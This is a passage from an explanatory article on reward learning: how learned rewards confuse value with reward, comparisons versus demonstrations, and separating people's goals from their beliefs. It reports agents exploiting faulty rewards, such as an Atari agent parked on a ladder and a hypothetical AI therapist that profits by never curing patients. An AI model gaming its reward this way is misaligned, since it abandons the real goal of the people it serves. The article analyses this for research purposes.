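The tipping point in the example is a little above 0.06, so an error of 5% does no harm. But Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

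They identify an environment as dangerous when it has both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value, low-reward states that it can visit often. Parking a car lacks the first kind of state, because a parked car can stay parked. This may help explain why Pan and colleagues could raise the reward around a turning point without trapping the car there.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar problem in an earlier study of agents that played Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there. It could stand on the ladder indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step toward a cure, but a cured patient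 leaves, so a therapist rewarded for each such step earns the most reward by never taking the patient further.

Inferred subgoals can cause the same problem. In BNIRL, only one subgoal is active at any point in a demonstration, so an agent that pursues the subgoals in order moves on after reaching each one. If someone instead combines them into a single reward function that rewards every visit, the agent may keep returning to whichever subgoal is easiest to revisit.

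### How comparisons turn value into reward

The theorem about slight conflation applies regardless of how the faulty reward arose. But Marklund and colleagues explain only how a learner acquires such a reward from people's choices between fragments of trajectories, not from demonstrations.

In this kind of learning, a person sees two short fragments and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each fragment, but people also look ahead. A chess player comparing two short sequences of moves will probably prefer the one that ends in a stronger position, even though neither includes a win.

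Suppose both fragments start in state s and last one step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The reward for s is the same in both, so it cancels. If the person also takes account of the future, the probability of choosing the fragment that ends in x is

$$\sigma\big(V_*(x) - V_*(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The standard method assumes that the same probability is σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)). With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, it therefore learns a reward equal to V* plus a constant, completely conflating reward with value. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than about 1.01. With longer fragments, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

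Inference from demonstrations is less prone to this error because the Boltzmann rule assumes that the demonstrator looks ahead. A learner that uses this rule can explain a visit to the instrumental goal by the reward that follows.

Looking ahead doesn't always corrupt the learned reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that if people judge fragments by how good the decisions were, the standard method learns approximately the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), and maximizing it still gives an optimal policy. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental goal has an advantage of 0 and staying there has −1.19, so the agent moves on.

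This defense works only if the learned advantage is accurate. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly with approximate advantages in several environments. Even an accurate advantage can become wrong when the environment changes, as the reward for going right in cell 2 did.

### Separating goals from beliefs

A person who looks ahead may also be wrong about what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure on the right. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right may tell it to go left. A learner that assumes the person understands how the grid works will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

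Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each fragment by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits both r and V to the person's choices. V represents what the person expects to happen after the fragment ends, and it doesn't have to be accurate. The learner can separate the two because r counts at every step and V only at the end. Two fragments that end in the same state have the same V, so a preference between them reflects only the rewards along the way.

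In one test, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward from both.

It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an error of 0.2 from guessing a reward of zero everywhere. Learning was slower when the value estimates were larger and faster when both fragments ended in the same state.

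The choice of fragments matters as much as the formula. One-step fragments that start in the same state, as in the derivation above, reveal only V when rewards depend on states, so we couldn't infer the reward from them even with this model. The method also relies on people choosing the way it assumes, and Marklund and Van Roy show that it too fails if people judge the quality of decisions based on false beliefs.

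Values are harder to infer from demonstrations than from choices between fragments, which can show whether the person likes what happened. A demonstration shows only what the person did, and they may have acted on a false belief about the result. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk.

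There is experimental evidence that expectations affect choices between fragments. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Each pair had one video of faster driving and one of more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, some participants had watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash.

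Those who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more often. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so the difference probably came from trust in the car, not from how much people valued speed. A method that ignored people's expectations would wrongly infer from this distrust that they disliked fast driving. But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a group that had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident in.

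Newer methods also allow for anticipation. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people consider the value of a fragment's last state and action. It assumes they understand how events would unfold under the policy they are judging, but not that they know the best policy.

### Breaking the link

An observer can learn more by changing the environment so that the means no longer leads to the end, as with the courier's café. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which combining behavior from several tasks reduced ambiguity about the reward.

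In the three-state example, it matters which link changes. Suppose a new shortcut leads from the common state straight to the terminal goal and takes as long as the old route to the instrumental goal. A demonstrator will start using the shortcut, which is informative. But someone comparing fragments will still prefer arriving at the instrumental goal to remaining in the common state, because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal. The difference in value hardly changes, from 18.63 to 18.60.

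Suppose instead that the instrumental goal leads back to the common state. The difference in value falls to −1, which is the true difference in reward. The choice model then predicts the person will pick the instrumental goal only 27% of the time. Someone who actually received a reward of 1 there would still pick it almost every time.

Changes like this reveal only differences that affect behavior. They would not reveal a potential-based bonus, but that would do no harm, since such a bonus doesn't change the best policy in any environment. The person also has to know about the change, as with the roadworks.

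### Asking about the means

Sometimes a means can't be separated from its end in practice. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't make vegetables unhealthy to test her motive, but it could ask what she would choose if both foods were equally healthy.

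Such questions work only if people can set the consequences aside. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared routes in a delivery game with known rewards: each move lost a point, each coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge routes only by the points earned so far, and others by how close each route came to the best possible play.

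When people were shown the relevant score for each route, or trained to calculate it, their choices shifted toward the routes that score favored. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects. People trained to count only the points so far continued to do so in a new game with different rewards. Training people to compare routes with the best possible play didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because the calculation was tiring.

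More consistent answers didn't always produce a better reward function. When people had learned to count only the points so far, the rewards inferred from their choices led to comparatively poor behavior, even though the learning method assumed they were choosing this way. The participants also had an easier task than Alice, because the researchers told them how many points everything was worth. Alice would have to work out how much she likes vegetables apart from what they do for her health.
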